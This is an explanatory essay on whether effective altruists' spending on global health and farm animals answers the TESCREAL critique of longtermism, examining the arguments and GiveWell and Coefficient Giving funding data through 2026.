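# Effective altruists' spending on present causes as a reply to the TESCREAL critique

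## What does the TESCREAL critique say about present harms?

The TESCREAL critique, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, attacks seven linked ideologies that they find among the people who build and fund advanced artificial intelligence. Two of these are effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now for the sake of people who may live in the distant future. Effective altruists often reply by pointing to their movement's spending on global health and farm animals.

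Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill named the movement in 2011. The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that its original concerns were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes his definition of it as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermists consider it the overriding priority.

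GiveWell and Coefficient Giving handle much of the money at issue. GiveWell evaluates charities and directs donations to cost-effective global health programmes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker in effective altruism. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's grants support global health and farm animal welfare, but also work on global catastrophic risks such as dangerous AI and engineered pandemics.

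### The seven ideologies

Gebru works on bias in AI systems and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres writes about the history of ideas on human extinction, and was a longtermist for years before turning against longtermism. The journal *First Monday* published their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", in April 2024. They had already explained the acronym and defined its parts in a public conversation in 2023, and Truthdig published the transcript as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

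Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance the human organism. Extropianism, which dates from the early 1990s, was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians emphasise an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses its makers, while cosmists look forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe. Rationalists try to train themselves to reason better. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn from optimising their thinking to optimising their morality, and longtermism as the view an effective altruist reaches after reading how big the universe is and how long it will stay habitable.

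The acronym began as shorthand, because spelling out each person's ties to the seven movements made the paper unmanageable. Torres gives the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, is close to the leading modern cosmist, has strong ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Gebru also groups the movements together because their members go to the same conferences and belong to each other's movements. Anuja Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), lists other common features, including an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse and great influence in the technology industry. Gebru and Torres also trace all seven movements, through transhumanism, to twentieth-century eugenics, and say that the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in them.

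### The argument from future people

According to Gebru and Torres, longtermists start from a premise many people would accept, that future people count, and then estimate how many there could be. Torres cites a figure of 10⁵⁸, most of them digital minds spread across the accessible universe, and compares it with the 1.3 billion people who now live in multidimensional poverty. If the aim is to benefit as many people as possible, Torres says, then for the longtermist "it's only rational to focus on them rather than current-day people".

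The number of future people matters to decisions today only if someone alive now can affect their lives. Reducing the risk of extinction would do so. If humanity dies out, none of those people will exist, so making extinction slightly less likely gives all of them a slightly better chance of existing. When a very small change in probability is multiplied by an enormous number of lives, the expected benefit can exceed any benefit to people alive today.

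Suppose a donor can spend $10 million on a health programme that will save 2,000 lives, or on research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Suppose also that survival would lead to 10¹⁵ future lives, a tiny fraction of Torres's figure. The research then saves 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, which is a million, or 500 times as many as the health programme. The same arithmetic can justify harm. A policy that reduced the risk by the same amount but caused 100,000 deaths today would still save a net 900,000 lives in expectation.

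These numbers are invented, and the result swings wildly with them:

| What the donor assumes | Expected lives from the research | Expected lives from the health programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ future lives, risk falls by one in a billion | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 10¹⁵ future lives, risk falls by one in a trillion | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10¹¹ future lives, risk falls by one in a billion | 100 | 2,000 |
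| Only the 8 billion people alive now count, risk falls by one in a billion | 8 | 2,000 |

Some philosophers hold that what matters is how well people's lives go, and that adding more people is in itself neither good nor bad. Population ethicists call this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, it is no loss if trillions of possible future people are never born. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* identifies two claims that set longtermists apart from others in population ethics. One is the rejection of neutrality, and the other is the empirical claim that humanity has reached a moment of unusual power and danger.

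How much the risk falls is just as contestable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, doubts about that risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Longtermists know that their argument relies on small probabilities. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) devote one section to the worry that their case depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs and another to the worry that nobody can foresee the very long-run effects of an act. They also argue that a version of their conclusion holds on any plausible non-consequentialist theory, so in their view a donor cannot avoid it by rejecting utilitarianism.

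The arithmetic settles the choice only for someone whose sole aim is to maximise expected value. A person who thinks the long-term future is one key priority among several can fund both the research and the health programme. Crary points out that MacAskill defends this weaker doctrine in his popular book *What We Owe the Future* and the stronger one in his scholarly work with Hilary Greaves. She criticises both.

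### Three meanings of "neglect"

The claim that longtermists neglect the present can mean that their doctrine implies neglect, whatever they actually do; that the movement gives too little to people alive now; or that its work on AI harms people alive now. These are separate claims about doctrine, allocation and harm, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Gebru and Torres plainly claim that longtermist doctrine gives present harms little weight. Torres says in the Truthdig conversation that, on the longtermist view, the value of an action "depends almost entirely on the far future effects". Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Globaia's digest of the 2024 paper includes a 2019 quotation in which Greaves and MacAskill say one may "simply ignore" the effects of the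 first 100 or even 1,000 years. But Torres stops short of saying that longtermists think present suffering does not matter. On Torres's account, they would call present harms bad in absolute terms and then add, "don't worry too much about them, because there are much bigger fish to fry".

That fairly describes where strong longtermism leads, but it describes the weak version poorly. Torres says that even moderate longtermists accept an obligation to colonise space and create as many people as possible, but nothing in MacAskill's definition commits anyone to that.

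The allocation claim gets much less support. Gebru comes closest to making it when she says that longtermism suits billionaires because nobody is telling them to "give away their resources right now for people who exist right now". Globaia's digest also recounts an episode that the paper takes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric that scored people partly by IQ, and gave low value to those who worked on poverty or climate and the highest value to those who worked on AI. If Cremer's account is right, it is some evidence of whom the organisation prized, but not of how money was divided among causes.

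Jaiswal reports the paper's claim that a group of current and former billionaires, including Moskovitz, has put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. Moskovitz also backs the main grantmaker for effective altruist work on global health, and effective altruism is part of the bundle, so the total cannot separate money for the far future from money for people who are poor today.

Gebru and Torres put the most emphasis on harm. In their summary of the paper, on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they say that the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most or all domains, has produced "systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power". Jaiswal explains how they think this happens. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. It needs vast amounts of energy and data,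 and the environmental costs fall most heavily on marginalised groups. Companies describe their products as if they were human-like beings, which makes it unclear who is responsible for them, and present the whole effort as a safety project.

Gebru describes Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said that five months of the work left him in a mental state that led to him losing his family. She also mentions artists whose work companies took without consent, refugees whom governments screen with AI at borders, people the police accuse because face recognition misidentified them, and a student who wrote to her after being falsely accused of plagiarism. She complains that people in the TESCREAL bundle dismiss such concerns "while actually helping bring them about" through the companies they work with. Whether they helped cause these harms depends on how far the movement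 drove the race to build AGI.

Gebru's example of Geoffrey Hinton is weaker than it looks. She says that when CNN asked Hinton, an AI pioneer, about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. This shows a famous scientist ranking a speculative catastrophe above present harms, which is the attitude she objects to. But Gebru herself says that Hinton had not been part of the TESCREAL bundle, and someone can fear an AI takeover within a few years for the sake of people already alive, without having any view about the next billion years.

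The victims on her list are mostly people whom AI companies and their customers have hurt. The children whom GiveWell's recommended programmes protect from disease hardly appear, and the critique comes closest to them in Torres's comparison with the 1.3 billion poor. Later writers have kept the emphasis on AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the TESCREAL argument to examine whom AI safety work protects. It finds that harms to Black and marginalised people have no place in the risk logic that decides when companies must act, a complaint that donating more bed nets would not address.

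### Crary's charge, and why the letters matter

Crary addresses charity more directly. She wrote in 2023 that longtermism "deflects from EA's wonted attention to current human and animal suffering". In her account, effective altruists were focused on a good cause, or at least a present one, and longtermists drew them away from it. Her main example is climate change, which Ord and MacAskill both rank below rogue AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to end humanity. She objects that this ranking gives less weight to the people climate change is already killing and displacing.

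She also cites a 2013 doctoral thesis in which the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, since people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and economically productive. Beckstead later added a note saying he does not think lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports the note and replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. The passage shows that longtermism can rank the claims of people alive today by the long-run effects of helping them, but it does not show where anyone donated.

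Crary thinks that effective altruists would correct only their newest error if they gave up longtermism and went back to working on poverty. She thinks their method is itself at fault, because by adding up wellbeing from a detached standpoint they miss the histories of injustice that keep people poor, and so help to leave those structures in place. She disagrees with Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty inspired effective altruism and who is sceptical of longtermism. Singer thinks that helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-run future, and will have been worth doing even if this turns out not to be a special moment in history.

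In 2023, Crary called longtermism an outgrowth of effective altruism. Crary (2026) reverses that order in the talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, saying that "Longtermism comes before not after EA". Bostrom made the utilitarian case for protecting a vast future in space in 2003, and Ord was collaborating with him by 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the rationalist blogs, used the words "effective altruism" in a 2007 post. These dates show that founders of the movement associated with people who were thinking about AI and the far future. They are weak evidence that the early work on poverty grew out of those associations, and Crary allows that effective altruism "wasn't AI-oriented" when it began. She also has different present harms in mind than she did in 2023. She says in the talk that no projection of future digital wellbeing can justify "neglecting harms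 AI is causing now", which brings her closer to Gebru's position.

Gebru and Torres know that effective altruism and longtermism are separate commitments. The two have separate letters in the acronym, and in the Truthdig conversation Gebru speaks of effective altruists "who are not necessarily Longtermists". When a donor who isn't a longtermist pays for malaria nets, the gift is a reason not to treat everyone in the TESCREAL bundle as sharing one set of priorities, but it isn't evidence about what longtermism implies. A gift from a committed longtermist would be better evidence, at least about how longtermists behave, but a spending total that combines both kinds of donor doesn't separate their gifts.

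## How does spending on global health and animals answer the critique?

The reply starts from a prediction. If longtermism made people neglect the present, a movement that adopted it would cut back its help for poor people and farm animals. Many effective altruists did adopt longtermism, and the movement went on paying for malaria nets and for campaigns to get hens out of cages. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

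1. If accepting longtermism made people neglect present suffering, funders who take the far future seriously would give little or nothing to present causes.
2. Effective altruist funders who take the far future seriously give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to present causes, and the money saves many lives.
3. They have reasons for this that are compatible with longtermism.
4. So accepting longtermism does not, in practice, make people neglect present suffering.

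No defender sets out the argument quite like this, and most argue only for the second premise. Without the third, a critic can say that funding for bed nets is left over from an older effective altruism, or is cover for the work on AI.

### Who makes the argument, and against whom

In Vox's *Caring about the future doesn’t mean ignoring the present* (2022), published when MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* had just come out, the journalist Kelsey Piper agreed with longtermists that people not yet born should be a key priority. She also thought effective altruists would do "an obvious and immediate harm" if they stopped helping people alive today. But GiveWell's figures suggested to her that the "trade-off is a myth", because the year when longtermism received so much attention was also the best ever for effective altruist funding of global health. Most Americans give little to charity,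 so AI charities and malaria charities can both grow by finding new donors instead of competing for existing ones. Piper admitted that the movement might have grown even faster without longtermism.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* in late 2023, after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive. He credits effective altruism with saving about 200,000 lives and moving 400 million chickens out of cages. To critics who call the global health work a distraction from the movement's real interests, he replies that movements are coalitions. His example is the Democratic Party, which supports both gun control and abortion rights without using either as a smokescreen for the other. He is proud of the AI work as well as the bed nets, and doesn't use the bed nets to excuse it.

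Neither of them mentions TESCREAL, and Piper wrote before Gebru and Torres had made the acronym public. Two defences from October 2026 respond to yet another opponent, the Trump administration, whose Department of War had posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, contrasts 340,000 lives with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Abi Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who joined the movement in 2017, lists bed nets, a malaria vaccine trial and work on lead poisoning in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, and complains that people judge the movement by a loud minority who expect AI to kill everyone. The administration's charge is in one respect the reverse of Gebru and Torres's. Singer quotes a White House memo that accuses effective altruists of "putting shrimp over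 families", so the administration is criticising them for the same spending on animals that helps them answer Torres.

Only Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, answers Torres directly. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of saving digital minds. Brennan sees the disagreement over climate change as factual, since whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan points out that a longtermist who took even that figure seriously would consider temporarily banning aeroplanes.

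### Why a longtermist might pay for bed nets

Brennan also supplies most of the third premise, beginning with the observation that large funders take a "portfolio" approach. The main example is worldview diversification, Coefficient Giving's policy of dividing its money among causes that rest on different assumptions. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which prioritize measurable gains in human wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and animals.

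Coefficient Giving divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It acknowledges the objection that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock, and that a philanthropist has even less reason to hedge because philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt. It replies that the uncertainty is partly about values. If chickens matter even a little, work against factory farming may do far more good per dollar than global health programmes, but if they don't matter at all, it does none. More evidence about chickens or malaria would not settle how much chickens matter.

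This explains the funder's behaviour well, but it is a poor defence of longtermism because, under the policy, the money for nets comes from a worldview that isn't longtermist. Coefficient Giving adds that it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated the rest, which strong longtermists already believe.

Even a strong longtermist could accept diminishing returns as a reason to spend on present causes. Brennan compares a funder to someone picking apples in an orchard, who does best by taking the low apples from many trees rather than stripping the fullest tree, where the last apples are hard to reach. The first few million dollars for pandemic research may do enormous good, but later millions may do much less, until the money would do more good buying bed nets.

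How soon that happens depends on the figures assumed. In the invented example of the donor with $10 million, returns to research would have to fall more than 500-fold before the next dollar did more good if spent on health. If the research reduced the risk by only a thousandth as much, the health programme would do more good from the first dollar. Coefficient Giving concedes that the argument has less force when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the others.

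Coefficient Giving does compare returns per dollar when it chooses among present causes. In its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the main reason for the grant is an estimate that, after it, GiveWell's next-best opportunity and Coefficient Giving's own would do about equal good per dollar. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, saw worldview diversification as another reason, because GiveWell's grants are safer than Coefficient Giving's own, but his co-author disagreed. Neither reason involves comparing bed nets with AI research, so the grant is no evidence that the returns to AI research have fallen far enough for nets to do more good per dollar.

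Brennan also argues that what is good for humanity in the short run is usually good for it in the long run, because people will cope better with future dangers if more of them are "well-fed, well-educated, and not sick with malaria". That is plausible, and close to Singer's view that reducing poverty is as good a bet for the long-run future as any. But it doesn't favour bed nets in particular. In his thesis, Beckstead also judged saving lives today by its long-run effects, and he favoured saving lives in rich countries.

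### How defenders count lives and animals

Singer and Olvera both take their figure of 340,000 lives from GiveWell. GiveWell (2021) explains the method on a page that it last updated in November 2025. It estimates what each programme costs per life saved, place by place, and divides the money it has directed by that cost. These are its averages for 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost of each item | Cost per life saved |
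|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
| Payments for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A | $2 per child supplied | $3,500 |

At those prices, saving one life takes roughly 900 nets, because most people who receive a net would have survived without it. An earlier version of the GiveWell page also lists adjustments for nets that develop holes, mosquitoes that become resistant to the insecticide, and families that don't use their nets. GiveWell also allows for the chance that somebody else would have paid for the nets. The cost per life saved varies by location. A $9.9 million grant for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, had an estimated cost of about $3,500 per life saved, which implies some 2,800 lives, while the estimate for a grant for the same medicine in Togo was $6,500.

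The total of 340,000 lives is a forecast, covering more than $1.45 billion that GiveWell directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024. GiveWell says that the money "will save" those lives, and Singer likewise writes that the charities are "expected to save" them, but Olvera writes that effective altruism "has saved" them. GiveWell says its cost-effectiveness estimates are often highly uncertain. It finalizes each estimate shortly before making the grant and doesn't change it afterwards, although it has begun to review grants after two or three years. For money directed before 2020, it assumes the average cost-effectiveness of 2021, which it thinks makes the total too low.

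GiveWell puts the total through 2025 at over 430,000 deaths averted, on a page of sources first published in 2019 and updated in October 2026. This count is later and broader, because for 2024 and 2025 it includes every grant whose main aim was to reduce deaths. The programmes GiveWell funded in 2025 account for about 86,000 (GiveWell, 2026).

Alexander calculated his figure of 200,000 lives saved separately and more roughly. He took the Against Malaria Foundation's own claim of 185,000 deaths prevented, added an estimate for another malaria charity, and rounded. In 2023 GiveWell estimated 159,000 lives saved by the money it had directed up to 2021, so his figure is at least in the right range.

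When it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its global health grants had saved over 100,000 lives. That figure is GiveWell's estimate, and it covers more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving had committed to programmes GiveWell recommended. GiveWell's own total includes grants that it recommends to large donors, and its 2023 page names Open Philanthropy among them. Adding the two figures to get 440,000 would therefore count many of the same children twice. The overlap may not be complete, because some of Coefficient Giving's money went to programmes outside GiveWell's top charities. The overlap also complicates Singer's description of the lives saved as the work of tens of thousands of donors, because one funder supplied so much of the money.

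The same announcement credits Coefficient Giving's work with improving the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, largely by getting companies to promise better conditions. It doesn't show how the organization reached that figure, but Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) shows how much such counts can vary. The French campaign group L214 estimated that a pledge by the chicken producer LDC would cover up to 400 million birds a year. Coefficient Giving estimated that this pledge and one by the German retailer Edeka would together affect about 165 million a year, or 19 million alive at any one time. The yearly figure is much larger because these chickens live for only about six weeks, and adding up the yearly figures soon gives a total in the billions.

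The pledges also help animals only if companies keep them. Companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, though Coefficient Giving expects the share to fall as later deadlines arrive. Even a fulfilled pledge improves an animal's life on a farm rather than saving it, so the 3 billion figure measures something different from the 340,000 figure.

### Crary's objection to the charity itself

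Alice Crary's objections would apply even if all of these estimates were right. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) argued that the movement owes its success to its compatibility with the political and economic institutions "responsible for some of the very harms it addresses". She wrote this two years before her attack on longtermism, and she was criticising the giving that defenders now cite. For example, a net protects a child from malaria but doesn't change what made the family too poor to buy one. She also objected to the movement's power over other people's work. In animal advocacy, she wrote, its ratings groups act as "king-makers", partly defunding organisations they deem ineffective and pressing others to change their missions.

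In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) argues that effective altruist principles recommend working for systemic change if the evidence suggests it would do more good than the alternatives, and that critics otherwise have no grounds for calling it the better option. He adds that effective altruists can't be as attached to easily measured results as critics suppose, since they also fund speculative work on preventing human extinction.

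The dilemma shows that effective altruism's principles don't rule out political reform. It is a weaker answer to Crary's complaint about what the movement's institutions do, which Chappell sets aside as sociology. It also works only if a donor can rank political reform and malaria nets by expected good, a way of thinking that Crary rejects. Coefficient Giving partly agrees with her when it says that some values can't be measured on a common scale.

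Some of the spending goes toward changing laws. Olvera mentions bans on the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. Coefficient Giving reports that Ghana passed air quality legislation in 2025 after modest grants for monitoring pollution. These are reforms within the existing order, and Crary would probably want more, but they go beyond handouts that leave everything as it was.

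### Which kinds of neglect the spending answers

Spending can't show that longtermist doctrine gives enough weight to present suffering, because people often fail to do what their doctrines imply. Brennan cites studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel which found that professional ethicists mostly ignore the findings of their field outside the classroom. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument because its conclusions have become too wild. Brennan describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets, and admits that nobody can find a principled place to stop. A critic can accept all of this and say that longtermists behave better than their theory.

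Some effective altruists would want to follow longtermism further. In a discussion of Piper's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that if dropping all work for present generations would lead to better outcomes, "we should be willing to do that". The arguments about diminishing returns and healthier societies do address longtermism, since they would give even a strict longtermist a reason to buy bed nets, but their strength doesn't depend on whether anyone has bought any.

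The reply hardly addresses the claim that the movement harms people through AI. Protecting children in Nigeria with bed nets does not address harm to the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. Brennan chose to concentrate on Torres and says little about such complaints. Alexander's list of effective altruists' achievements even helps Gebru's case, because it includes developing the training technique behind ChatGPT and helping to found the AI company Anthropic, along with saving lives.

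The spending is direct evidence of how effective altruists allocate their money. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million that year for work on people and farm animals, though the two sums overlap. Effective altruists have not abandoned the living, but Gebru and Torres barely claim that they have. The totals also don't show whether the movement would have given more to present causes without longtermism. Another commenter on the Forum, who works full time on existential risk, made this objection to Piper. GiveWell could have grown even if longtermism drew money and careers away from present causes, and the commenter guessed that GiveWell's charities would have had even more support without it.

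## Has the money moved from global health to AI?

Coefficient Giving has moved a large share of its giving towards AI. The shift is smaller across effective altruism as a whole, and global health still received more than any other cause in 2025. The broadest count comes from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that more than 70 organisations working on effective altruist principles moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Half of the 2025 total went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. Coefficient Giving, which supplied half of that total, gave about 35% of its money to global health, 50% to catastrophic risks and 10% to animal welfare.

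These numbers are rough. Moore rounded the shares heavily and used an AI model to help calculate them. Several funders didn't provide their figures, including one that probably gave more than $10 million to AI safety, so the true share for catastrophic risks may be slightly higher.

### Whose donations count?

The answer for 2025 depends on whether GiveWell's donors count as effective altruists. Multiplying Moore's shares by his totals gives these approximate sums:

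| Whose giving is counted | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | $2 billion | $1 billion (50%) | $600 million (30%) | $200 million (10%) |
| Coefficient Giving alone | $1 billion | $350 million (35%) | $500 million (50%) | $100 million (10%) |
| Network without GiveWell | $1.5 billion | $550 million (37%) | $600 million (40%) | $150 million (10%) |
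| Network without either | $490 million | $200 million (40%) | $100 million (20%) | $50 million (10%) |

Without GiveWell, catastrophic risks get slightly more money than global health, though rounding could easily account for the difference. If even a tenth of the money from GiveWell's donors came from effective altruists, the two causes would get about the same amount.

More than 35,000 people gave through GiveWell in 2025, and GiveWell counts over 160,000 since it began. Those counts don't distinguish effective altruists from people who just wanted a good malaria charity. When Animal Charity Evaluators surveyed its own donors, 72% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. It warns that the sample may not represent all of its donors, and GiveWell probably appeals to a wider public. Even an exact count of effective altruist donors wouldn't show how much they gave, because a few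 gifts of $1 million or more can add up to more than thousands of small ones.

Moore counts gifts by where they go rather than by what the donor believes, so his totals are a poor test of how longtermism affects giving. Coefficient Giving is a better test because the same organisation weighs both global health and AI, and it still gave about a third of its money to global health.

Moore's figure for GiveWell also measures donations received, which can be much larger than grants made. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), the organisation raised $616 million that year, up 49% from 2024, but directed only $427 million, up 8%. GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money to cover that year's grants, so much of what it raised in 2025 will fund later work. Coefficient Giving supplied $128 million of the $427 million, leaving about $300 million from everyone else, compared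 with the $490 million in Moore's total. Using the lower figure reduces global health's share of the network's money to about 47%, still well above the 33% for catastrophic risks.

### Why Davis finds so little for global health

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis counts roughly $840 million in Coefficient Giving grants for 2025, with nearly $490 million (58%) for "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million (18%) for global health and development. Coefficient Giving itself reports over $1 billion in total and over $400 million for people and farm animals.

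Davis and Moore nearly agree about catastrophic risks, since half of $1 billion is $500 million. They disagree about global health, where Moore's share implies about $350 million. Part of the difference probably comes from the categories. The $400 million that Coefficient Giving reports for people and farm animals covers sickle cell tests, malaria research, welfare reforms for chickens, and campaigns to legalise more housing in California and Washington state. That figure is too high as a measure of spending on the health of the world's poor, because it includes the housing and chicken work.

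Davis's $150 million for global health may be too low, because the public database of effective altruist grants he used may exclude from Coefficient Giving's total the grants it makes on GiveWell's recommendation. An earlier compilation, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), did this so that the grants would count only once, under GiveWell. If Davis's database does the same, his figure omits up to $128 million. Adding the full amount would raise his global health total to about $280 million and his overall total to about $970 million, close to what Coefficient Giving reports.

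Unpublished grants could also fill that gap, and they might shift the shares the other way. In November 2025 a reader of *Historical EA funding data* pointed out that as much as half of the year's spending on catastrophic risks might be missing from Coefficient Giving's public list. Some of those grants have probably appeared since. If most of the money still missing when Davis did his count was for AI, he understated AI's share as well as global health's.

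The $128 million is also a rough estimate of the overlap between GiveWell's and Coefficient Giving's totals. Adding $427 million to $400 million and subtracting that overlap leaves about $700 million for present causes from the two organisations together, including the housing campaigns.

### Shares and sums since 2022

*Historical EA funding data* first reported that effective altruist grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that funders were cutting global health grants to pay for AI. The author withdrew some of these conclusions after readers supplied missing data. The records are better for 2022 to 2024, when grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animals, after inflation. Within the longtermist category, a quick breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants suggested that AI was receiving more than in earlier years, while spending on the other risks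 had stayed about the same.

The larger change came in 2025. For 2024, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) also put global health at about half of the total, but catastrophic risks at only 20%. With totals of $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, each year's shares imply that global health grew from about $600 million to $1 billion, while catastrophic risks grew by nearly as much, from about $240 million to $600 million.

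Part of the increase for catastrophic risks may come from a change in categories. In 2024 Moore and Hoeijmakers placed 10% of the money in a separate category for "meta" charities, which support other charitable work instead of doing it themselves, but the 2025 estimate has no such category. The change matters most for Coefficient Giving. Its share for catastrophic risks appears to rise from 20% to 50%, but another 20% of its 2024 giving was classed as "meta". Its own figures for AI safety and biosecurity, which include money for building the field of AI safety, imply a smaller rise, from about 30% of its giving in 2024 to about 40% in 2025.

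The figures for AI and biosecurity come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They appear here beside its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations:

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
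| GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety and gave GiveWell's programmes the same amount as before. Until July 2026 it seemed likely to widen the gap between the two, with $175 million for GiveWell and perhaps six times as much for AI. It then raised GiveWell's allocation to $1 billion, which makes the two roughly level for 2026. It is also expanding its other work on health and farm animals, so present causes may receive at least as much from it in 2026 as AI does.

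### The $1 billion for GiveWell

The new allocation nearly doubles the total Coefficient Giving had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. However, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state".

The main reason is that Coefficient Giving expects far more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from other donors, some of them newly rich from the AI boom. If those donors will later fund the best programmes, a dollar does more good now, while cheap ways to save lives still lack funding. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums well.

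Forecasts about AI were a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures think that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less health aid. A funder with a fixed sum for global health would then do better to spend it soon. A belief in rapid AI progress therefore led a funder to help poor people sooner, the opposite of what one would expect from the TESCREAL critique. The same belief is also driving the growth in AI grants.

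Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains how uncertain the plan is. The future money depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that their owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health and wellbeing. These factors multiply together, so if each were half of what Coefficient Giving expects, only an eighth of the money would arrive. Coefficient Giving considers a much larger sum just as likely as a very small one.

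More money also means somewhat less good per dollar. Coefficient Giving had been looking for health grants that would buy a year of healthy life for about $50 and will now pay up to $100. GiveWell has lowered its standard too, from eight times its benchmark to six, which it thinks may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year. The $1 billion will do a great deal of good, but probably less than ten times as much as $100 million did.

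Help can also arrive years after the money for it is committed. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell for the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million of this, some of it from the $1 billion commitment. The grant will buy about 90 million nets, which the foundation plans to distribute in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects to make about $1 billion in grants this year from all its donors combined (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Donors other than Coefficient Giving gave it over $500 million in 2025, so it may well carry part of the commitment into later years.

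The 2026 totals for AI also include multi-year commitments, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Comparing one year's commitments to AI with one year's payments for health would therefore exaggerate the shift. If the GiveWell allocation has to last for several years, its sudden increase also exaggerates the recovery of global health.

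### The share for animals

Animal welfare receives much less than either global health or AI, but its share of the network's money rose from about 7% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025. In dollars, it rose from $84 million to between $150 million and $200 million. The $200 million figure is 10% of the $2 billion total, and the $150 million figure comes from adding up the organisations' individual figures.

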